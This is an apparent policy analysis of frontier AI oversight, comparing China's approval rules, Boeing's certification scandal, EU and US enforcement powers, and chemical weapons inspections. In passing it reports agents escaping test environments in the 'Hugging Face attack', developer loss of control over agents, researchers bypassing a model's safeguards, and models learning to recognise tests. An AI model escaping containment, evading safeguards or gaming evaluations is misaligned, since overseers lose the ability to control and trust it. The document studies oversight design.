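China comes closest to requiring official approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" (translation used in Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). In practice, that means almost any chatbot open to the public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

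Older rules set out the assessment and filing procedures. Rules from 2018 require the provider to assess itself or hire an outside firm, and to send the report to local internet and police authorities before the launch. Rules from 2022 require the provider to file details of the algorithm within ten working days of starting the service, and officials then have 30 working days to process a complete application.

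Chinese officials have applied the filing requirement for generative AI services as an approval process, although as written it appears to require only notification. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after officials had cleared it. By the end of 2024, officials had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services.

In early 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed criteria that became the basis of a national standard in 2025. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and at most 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The limit on needless refusals is a good idea, because without it a developer could pass with a model that refuses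 too often to be useful.

These figures suit a content regulator. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which might be tolerable for insults but not for working instructions for a nerve agent. The measures require content to uphold "core socialist values", and many of the listed risks are political. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could run a dangerous model internally without filing anything.

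Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models, so approval before release evidently doesn't have to stop an industry. But it is uncertain how long approval would take if officials tested seriously for hacking or weapons skills. Carvao reports that Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, fears such reviews would make innovation "move at the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, would accept a review of a few days or weeks. Carvao wants Congress to limit reviews to clearly defined capabilities and set timelines, and warns that they could otherwise gradually become licensing.

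The June 2026 presidential order cannot serve as a basis for licensing. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory alternative, under which the most powerful developers would have to submit models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would still be weaker than requiring models to pass the tests.

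### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs the government's approval before it can carry passengers, but the manufacturer's employees do much of the work behind that approval. American law lets the aviation regulator, the FAA, delegate certification tasks. In 2009 the FAA authorised Boeing to run a certification unit staffed by Boeing employees. The unit later had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

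Before 2009, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers to act for it, and they reported to the FAA. In the new unit, Boeing chose the members, who reported to Boeing managers.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The software relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly, so one faulty sensor could keep forcing the nose down.

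Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. At least four members of the certification unit knew of this and did not tell the FAA, according to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee. Key FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and the agency let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual.

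The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

Pressure on the certifiers was part of the problem. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the unit's members who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Public officials also made serious mistakes. After the Indonesian crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Bringing all certification back into the agency would not have prevented that decision.

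Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA approves the individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit.
- FAA safety advisers keep in direct contact with those members, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command.
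- The FAA may not delegate findings on a new critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

The FAA also took back the job of inspecting and certifying each new MAX as it left the factory. It let Boeing resume part of this work in September 2025, in alternate weeks, so that officials could compare the company's inspections with their own.

A rule against delegating the assessment of anything new would let an authority delegate very little in AI, because almost every frontier model has new abilities. The authority could still leave routine work to private assessors, such as repeating an established test on an updated model, and judge for itself any ability that no earlier model had. The duty to disclose changes would be easier to apply to AI. A developer that gives its agents new permissions after an assessor has examined the old ones should tell the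 assessor before the agents use them.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the assessor

| Assessor | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | The developer, from a list of designated firms | The developer | The developer can go elsewhere; the notifying authority can withdraw the designation |
| Compliance auditor in the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | The developer |
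| IVO in the July text | The developer, from licensed firms | Presumably the developer | The developer, unless regulations prevent it; the Under Secretary can revoke the licence |
| Boeing's certification unit before the 2020 reform | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing; the FAA could withdraw the whole authorisation |
| Boeing's certification unit now | Boeing, with FAA approval of each member | Boeing | As before, with penalties for interference |

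An IVO is more independent than a Boeing engineer because it can lose one client and keep its others. But a developer that dislikes its IVO's reports could hire another, and section 5 of the July text neither restricts dismissal nor requires the developer to explain it.

The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported an experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the normal system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when true emissions were well above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund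 and had other teams repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment tested these changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund and repeat measurements. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure twice than a model's tendency to deceive. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than the usual appeals to auditors' professionalism.

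Trahan has moved towards this approach. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The revision would let the government assign evaluators to developers, which would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient firm. But officials could misuse the power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that under the July text the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. An official with close ties to the White House could send a friendly evaluator to one company and a hostile one to its competitor.

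Drawing the evaluator by lot from the qualified firms would prevent this. Developers could pay into a common fund, and ending an assignment early could require the authority's consent. The July text already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, so officials could repeat some of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. With only a few qualified firms, conflicts of interest might leave just one candidate for a given developer and make the lottery pointless. Even then, the developer would not control the evaluator's fee or dismissal.

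### Immature tests and changing models

Independent assessors still need tests that reliably measure what they want to know. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls such tests "notoriously difficult" to build and finds little agreement about the key risks.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 10 per cent of the models that developers submit are dangerous, and the test catches 70 per cent of those and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 30 dangerous and 855 safe ones would get certificates, so the share of certified models that are dangerous would be

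30 / (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4 per cent.

The certificate has cut the risk by about two thirds. If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, the share rises to

80 / (80 + 855) ≈ 8.6 per cent.

That is hardly better than choosing a model without a certificate, and it could be worse if hospitals and banks relaxed their own checks because they trusted the certificate.

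The figures are invented, and no one knows the real ones. An authority could estimate how often its tests miss faults by giving assessors models with known faults planted in them, as Marks and colleagues did when they gave a model a hidden objective. An IVO that missed most of the planted faults should not get a licence, even if its plan is impressive. The July text requires applicants to describe their methods but not to show that those methods find faults.

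Until tests improve, assessors can certify what a developer did with more confidence than they can certify that a system is safe. They can establish that the developer ran the tests it promised, that two people approved the release, or that monitoring was on during a training run. A certificate limited to such facts would reassure the public less than a certificate of safety, but a later incident would be less likely to prove it wrong.

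Models also change after assessors have examined them. A developer may update a model every few weeks, while an EU certificate can last four years. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the developer described in advance and the original assessment covered. This exemption is practical for a medical scanner that adapts to a new hospital, but a developer of general-purpose agents can rarely predict which abilities the next round of training will add.

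A model's risk can also rise while its weights stay the same. A model that was safe as a chat assistant may become dangerous when its developer lets it run programs, lets customers fine-tune it or publishes the weights. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification sensibly covers such changes in deployment. Certificates should account for them too, by naming the tools, safeguards and kind of access that the assessor tested. A certificate for a closed chat assistant would then lapse on the day its developer turns the model into an agent.

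## Orders, fines and stopping a model

A lapsed certificate or an alarming test result does not by itself change what a developer does. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to it until the company could show that such testing was safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The company was free to ignore them. An authority with legal powers can order the same thing, and in the EU it can take a model off the market.

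### From advice to withdrawal in the EU

The AI Office's advice during its informal talks with developers binds nobody. Its power to change a developer's conduct comes from Article 93 of the AI Act. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can "request" that a developer:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
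- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a "request", so the word is misleading. Withdrawal stops the developer from supplying the model to anyone new. A recall also aims to get back or disable what customers already have.

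The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as reporting incidents and protecting the weights. If a developer kept the weights of the example model on a badly protected server, the Commission could fine the company or restrict the model, but it would apparently have to evaluate the model before it could order better security. This is probably a drafting gap, and it is awkward because the missing duties matter most for frontier models.

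A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments. If the company in the example promised to give its model's hacking tools only to vetted customers, the Commission could make the promise binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action. EU competition law has a similar procedure, as Christoph points out. The Commission gets a binding promise without proving a breach, and the developer avoids a finding against it. But the developer proposes the terms, and a promise about one model's safeguards may mean little a year later. The Commission can reopen a case if the commitments don't work, the developer breaks them, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

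The Commission's July 2026 regulation allows it to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the evidence must at first sight show a breach. The regulation sets no limit on how long such a measure lasts.

CCIA Europe objected to this power in the draft. It argued that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the act, and that developers would have no right to be heard. The objection to adding powers is serious, and the first developer to receive such an order will probably raise it in court. The complaint about hearings is weaker, because a recital of the act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules. Those rules normally allow a company at least ten working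 days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review its decision.

| Step | What the Commission has to show | How the developer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in informal talks | Nothing | It can ignore the advice |
| Binding commitment | That the offer addresses a systemic risk at EU level | It proposes the terms |
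| Order to comply | That the measure is necessary and appropriate for duties under Articles 53 and 54 | Normally at least ten working days to comment |
| Order to reduce a risk | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | The same |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | That the measure is necessary and appropriate; the article sets no higher standard | The same |
| Interim measure | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and first-sight evidence of a breach | The same, but possibly after the order takes effect |
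| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, with access to the file |

Oddly, the test for a recall, the most drastic measure, is vaguer than the test for an order to add a safeguard. In practice the Commission would still need strong evidence for a recall, because EU courts require its measures to be proportionate.

Before the Commission fines a developer, it gives the developer every document mentioned in its preliminary findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, apart from the Commission's internal papers, but may not show it to their client. The developer's written reply can be up to 50 pages long. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information,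 restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court.

A developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judges can annul an unlawful order but not replace it with their own. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### What a breach costs

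Article 101, as published by the European Commission, caps the fine for any breach by a developer of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This includes refusing the Commission information or access to a model. Christoph gives the maximum for such a refusal as 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure probably comes from Article 99 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*), which covers misleading answers to notified bodies and national authorities.

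For a developer with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum is

0.03 × €30 billion = €900 million.

A 1 per cent ceiling would limit the fine for refusing access to €300 million. A company that expected an evaluation to reveal a serious breach could then save up to €600 million by refusing access. Using a single ceiling for both offences removes that incentive.

American state penalties are far smaller. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to recover them. New York's RAISE Act will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table shows how long the same developer would need to bring in each sum in revenue, treating one dollar as one euro.

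| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €900 million | 11 days |
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 18 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 53 minutes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, ignoring an order to stop or correct a breach | 30 million won, about $20,000 | 20 seconds |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), breach of an emergency order | $10 million a day | 3 hours for each day |
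| Lieu bill, breach of a shutdown order | $20 million a day | 6 hours for each day |

A court could count several violations, so a penalty in California might reach tens of millions of dollars. Even that would be a minor expense for this developer, which would probably worry more about the publicity.

A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales could be fined at most €15 million under the European rules, because the limit based on a percentage of turnover exceeds that amount only when turnover is above €500 million.

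Even the European fine may not deter a developer that is racing its competitors. If releasing a model two months early is worth €500 million and the developer sees a one-in-three chance of the full €900 million fine, the expected cost is €300 million, and the developer can still expect to gain €200 million by breaking the rules. The fine also comes after the release, so for a model that could help someone build a weapon, an order issued in time to prevent harm is more valuable than any later penalty.

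Article 101 is also weak against a developer that keeps disobeying an order. It mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally means a sum for each day of disobedience, but sets no rate for them and does not clearly authorise them. If a developer kept selling a model that the Commission had told it to withdraw, and the model brought in €60 million a day, the developer would recover a €900 million fine in 15 days. The Commission could presumably fine it again after another round of preliminary findings. The daily penalties in the American bills fit this situation better, although $10 million a day would be too low for a model bringing in that much.

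### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has no authority that can order a developer to change its testing, so its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

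These laws do not require Bonta to show a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so the emergency office's view that the attack was not reportable does not block his case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed obvious signs of escape in the preceding weeks and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 publicly.

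Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which says the response included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI answers that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI also objects to being singled out for a problem it says every major laboratory has found. That objection is fair as a point about consistency, but it is a weak defence because other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's statements accurate.

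The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The total penalty could be much larger if the judge counted violations by how many people the misleading statements reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

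The other remedies Bonta wants matter more. They are the profits from the alleged violations, repayment for people who lost money, and an order to end the dangerous practices. A judge could require isolated test environments or constant monitoring, which SB 53 does not empower officials to impose. The state can also use the court's procedures for obtaining evidence to seek the records that its subpoenas did not produce.

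But a judge has no laboratory to test whether an environment is secure and will depend on each side's experts. A contested case can take years, and the judgment will bind only OpenAI. A specialised authority could write one rule for every developer and update it when the technology changed. Lawsuits of this kind would probably still be possible under the federal FRONTIER Act, which would preserve generally applicable state laws, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

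### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed power to stop a model. Section 8 of the July text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, and it could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only where safeguards are missing.

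The Secretary starts with a provisional order, on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary served the order on 1 March, events would run as follows:

1. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
2. The Secretary holds the hearing and decides within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
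3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
4. A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding on the facts at that time.

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer has met its conditions or the danger has passed. A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. Wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, so an executive could not treat the daily penalty as just a cost of business.

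The July text gives officials few powers between receiving reports and issuing emergency orders. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, objects that under the bill officials "can see a lot, but still only act on large events". The bill defines a catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does. If agents keep escaping from a badly built test environment without causing harm on that scale, the developer must report each escape, but the Secretary may have no ground for an emergency order. The November revisions would add corrective orders, which could fill this gap, but they don't yet specify what evidence officials would need or what right of appeal the developer would have.

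A bill from Representative Ted Lieu, co-sponsored by Nathaniel Moran, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A company without the switch would be fined up to $2 million a day. Requiring the switch in advance is sensible, because an order to stop thousands of agents won't work if the developer can't find them all.

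Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a broader bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge such a decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is not part of those talks, published a six-point framework in October. An aide said it could lead to civil or criminal penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, also exists only as an outline.

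| Proposal | Text | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Full bill from July; summary of the November revisions | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Lieu bill | Bill introduced in July | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | None published by mid-September | The government; details undecided | Before the release of a model it judges unsafe |
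| Cantwell framework | Six principles, no bill text | Undecided | Undecided |

### What stopping a model involves

A model that customers use online is the easiest to stop, because it runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can switch it off within minutes. It is harder to avoid harming those who depend on the model, such as a hospital that uses it to sort test results. Officials can reduce the damage by restricting only the dangerous function or by letting customers return to an older model. In the hacking example, the developer could stop the model from running programs and leave the chat assistant on.

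A narrow order works only if the company can carry it out. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users. The department lifted the controls later that month.

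Stopping a model that a developer uses only internally means halting its agents, cancelling their permissions and blocking access to its weights. The EU's powers of withdrawal and recall are poorly suited to this case because they concern models on the market, whereas the FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use. Outsiders would not notice if the developer restarted the model, so the order needs inspectors or tamper-proof logs to verify compliance. It should also forbid the developer from deleting the model, because investigators may need to query it.

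Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can stop the model completely. Officials can make the developer take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove theirs. But if 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99 per cent of them obey a request to delete, 100 copies remain, and any of them can be copied again. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would not bind an unconnected person who downloaded the model earlier and works alone. Orders against open-weight models therefore have to come before publication, which is the best argument for the EU's interim measures.

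The FRONTIER Act also tries to stop developers from evading an order by releasing the forbidden model in another form. Unless an order says otherwise, it covers fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's output.

### Political misuse and the right to a judge

An official who can stop a model can also use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor. The Defense Department's lawsuits with Anthropic and the White House's secret testing framework make this danger easy to imagine in the United States. The June export controls took two models offline without any AI safety law, so refusing to pass such a law doesn't keep politics out of these decisions. A good law could restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

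Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions. These limits are useful, but an administration could avoid the exclusivity rule by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

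The bill's treatment of provisional orders is its worst flaw. No court may review one until the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a judge may never examine it, even though the delay could have let a competitor take the market. The bill also does not require provisional orders to be published. Someone the Secretary appoints can run the hearing, and the Secretary makes the final decision. Courts can still hear claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but this exception does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid law to punish a company for its politics.

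Older regimes, such as those for banking and aviation, provide faster review. A bank that receives a temporary cease-and-desist order from its federal regulator has ten days to ask a district court to set it aside. A pilot or airline whose certificate the FAA revokes in an emergency can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must answer within five days. In both cases the order normally stays in force during the review, so the public remains protected. Congress could give AI developers the same right to quick review without weakening emergency orders, and could let the judge read classified evidence in private.

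A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order remains in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. That deference makes sense when officials have tested the model and explained their reasoning, but less so when they have skipped the technical assessment. The bill requires that assessment for a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the finding. Requiring the Secretary to publish methods before the first emergency would give judges something to check the order against.

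Officials may also be too slow to use a stopping power. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the EU had done so. It had the authority all along, and after the first crash it had predicted more deaths. An AI authority will face similar pressure to delay when the model earns billions. A statute can counter some of this pressure by requiring officials to give written reasons when they decline to act on a referral. The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for the Secretary to answer when an IVO warns of an imminent catastrophe.

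## National authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in its 193 member states. A national office in each country collects information from companies, and an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, verifies it on site. No one outside a country has a comparable right to check whether its national AI authority is doing its job.

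Chemicals, like AI systems, can have both harmless and dangerous uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. The treaty lets companies make it but requires governments to track where it goes.

### What governments do and what inspectors do

Under Article VII of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each member state must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids states to do, and must extend that law to its citizens abroad. It must also designate a National Authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the other member states.

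The treaty specifies little about how a national authority should be organized. According to the OPCW, it can be one or two people in a ministry if the country has little chemical industry, or a separate agency if it has a lot. Its powers come from national law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act obliges companies, universities and individuals to supply information and admit OPCW inspectors. Australia's act (Australian Government, 2014) also provides for national inspectors, who carry out their own compliance inspections.

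OPCW inspectors cannot fine a company or close a plant. If they find something wrong, the OPCW's director-general asks the government to explain, and takes unresolved doubts to an Executive Council of 41 member states. Only national prosecutors can punish the company, and some have no suitable law. The OPCW (2026) reported in March that 131 of the 193 members had laws covering all the initial measures the treaty requires. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 26 had no such law or had not reported one. Many of these countries make few chemicals, but traffickers can choose to operate there.

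### The schedules

The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, based roughly on their commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare, according to UK Government guidance (2016). A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, because these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

| Category | Examples | Declaration above | Inspection above | Minimum notice | Longest routine visit |
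|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g a year for research or medicine; any amount for defence work | Every declared facility | 24 hours; 72 for a first visit | Not fixed in the treaty |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, amiton, thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
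| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons.

The schedules determine what governments must declare, but any toxic chemical, scheduled or not, counts as a banned weapon if someone makes it for a prohibited purpose. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was not on any schedule, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 with effect from 7 June 2020.

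### One plant's year

A British company that planned to make 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026 would have to declare it and would be subject to inspection. The chemical is in the part of Schedule 2 where declarations start at one tonne and inspections at ten.

1. **Forecast.** Britain had to tell the OPCW by 2 November 2025 how much the plant expected to make and when. The national office therefore needed the company's figures earlier. It sent the whole country's forecast for Schedules 2 and 3 on 23 September. If the company adds a production run later, the OPCW must hear of it at least five days before the run begins.
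2. **Selection.** The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 plants by risk, including how toxic the chemical is and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons. It must choose in a way that keeps the company from predicting the date, and can make at most two routine visits a year.
3. **Notice.** If the inspectors plan to arrive at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 9 June, the OPCW must notify the British government by 9 a.m. on Sunday.
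4. **Visit.** The company briefs the inspectors for at most three hours. They then examine the pipes, storage areas and waste equipment, compare production records with the declaration, and look for chemicals the company did not declare. Staff take samples while the inspectors watch. The inspectors can interview anyone at the plant, but a government representative has the right to be present.
5. **Report.** If the visit ends on 13 June, the inspectors explain their preliminary findings within 24 hours and finish a confidential report by 23 June. The government can add comments, and the report reaches the director-general by 13 July.
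6. **Past production.** By 31 March 2027, Britain must declare how much the plant actually made.

The plant would have no inspection in most years. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) gives the British National Authority's figures. In the ten years to 2025, British organisations made 105 annual Schedule 2 declarations and the OPCW made 11 Schedule 2 inspections in Britain, about one for every ten declarations. Some of the plants were probably below the inspection threshold, so a plant making 40 tonnes could expect somewhat more frequent inspections.

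For Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemicals, the OPCW picks plants with a weighted lottery. The treaty caps the number of these inspections in each country at

3 + 5 per cent of the declared plants, or 20, whichever is lower.

Britain made 70 such declarations in 2024. If each covered one plant, the cap was three plus 5% of 70, which allows six inspections, and Britain received six. A country with 1,000 plants would have at most 20 inspections a year, so inspectors would visit each plant at most once every 50 years on average. The cap prevents a few large countries from using up the inspectors' time, but it also makes any one plant less likely to be inspected in countries with more plants.

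The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2025, down from its usual 241 before the pandemic. Of the 200, 130 were to be at plants making ordinary organic chemicals. Britain had five inspections that year, three at ordinary chemical plants and two at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. Inspectors took samples at only one of the three plants.

The British office deals with about 350 organisations a year. It collects declarations through a secure online database and forwards them to the OPCW through another secure system. In 2025, 253 organisations also gave it figures on quantities too small for an individual declaration. The OPCW uses national totals to compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. Britain also licensed 11 organisations to make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals in 2025.

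### Missing cylinders in Syria

The OPCW depends on a country's National Authority to protect evidence until inspectors arrive. In August 2025, it received information about undeclared items near Aleppo, including 75 cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. It postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. According to the OPCW (2026), its staff told Syria's National Authority to safeguard the items in place.

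When inspectors arrived in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone and someone had emptied more than a dozen large storage containers. Officials from the National Authority said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day the Syrian authorities reported that the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and had apparently passed through a scrapyard. The authorities opened an investigation.

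Syria is an extreme case, where a new government is trying to account for its predecessor's weapons after a civil war. But any international inspectorate without its own guards has the same weakness. An AI authority that ordered a developer to preserve its logs would also need a way to confirm that the developer had done so.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. A member that suspects another of hiding something can request a challenge inspection of any place in that country, and the suspected country cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither country may vote.

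The inspected government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border or airport. It then has up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site's perimeter and can argue about the boundary for another 72. It must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so the longest delay after a minimum notice is

12 + 108 = 120 hours, or five days.

The team monitors vehicles leaving the site while it waits, and can take air and soil samples around the edge. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the government agrees.

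No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. The threat of one may deter cheating, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since the OPCW spent more than 11 years questioning a Syrian declaration that it considered inaccurate and incomplete. Special investigations under way in Syria may have made a challenge seem unnecessary. But requesting one also means formally accusing another government, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser may look foolish or have to pay some of the cost.

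Governments have used a milder procedure, under which a country must answer another's questions within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states used it to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

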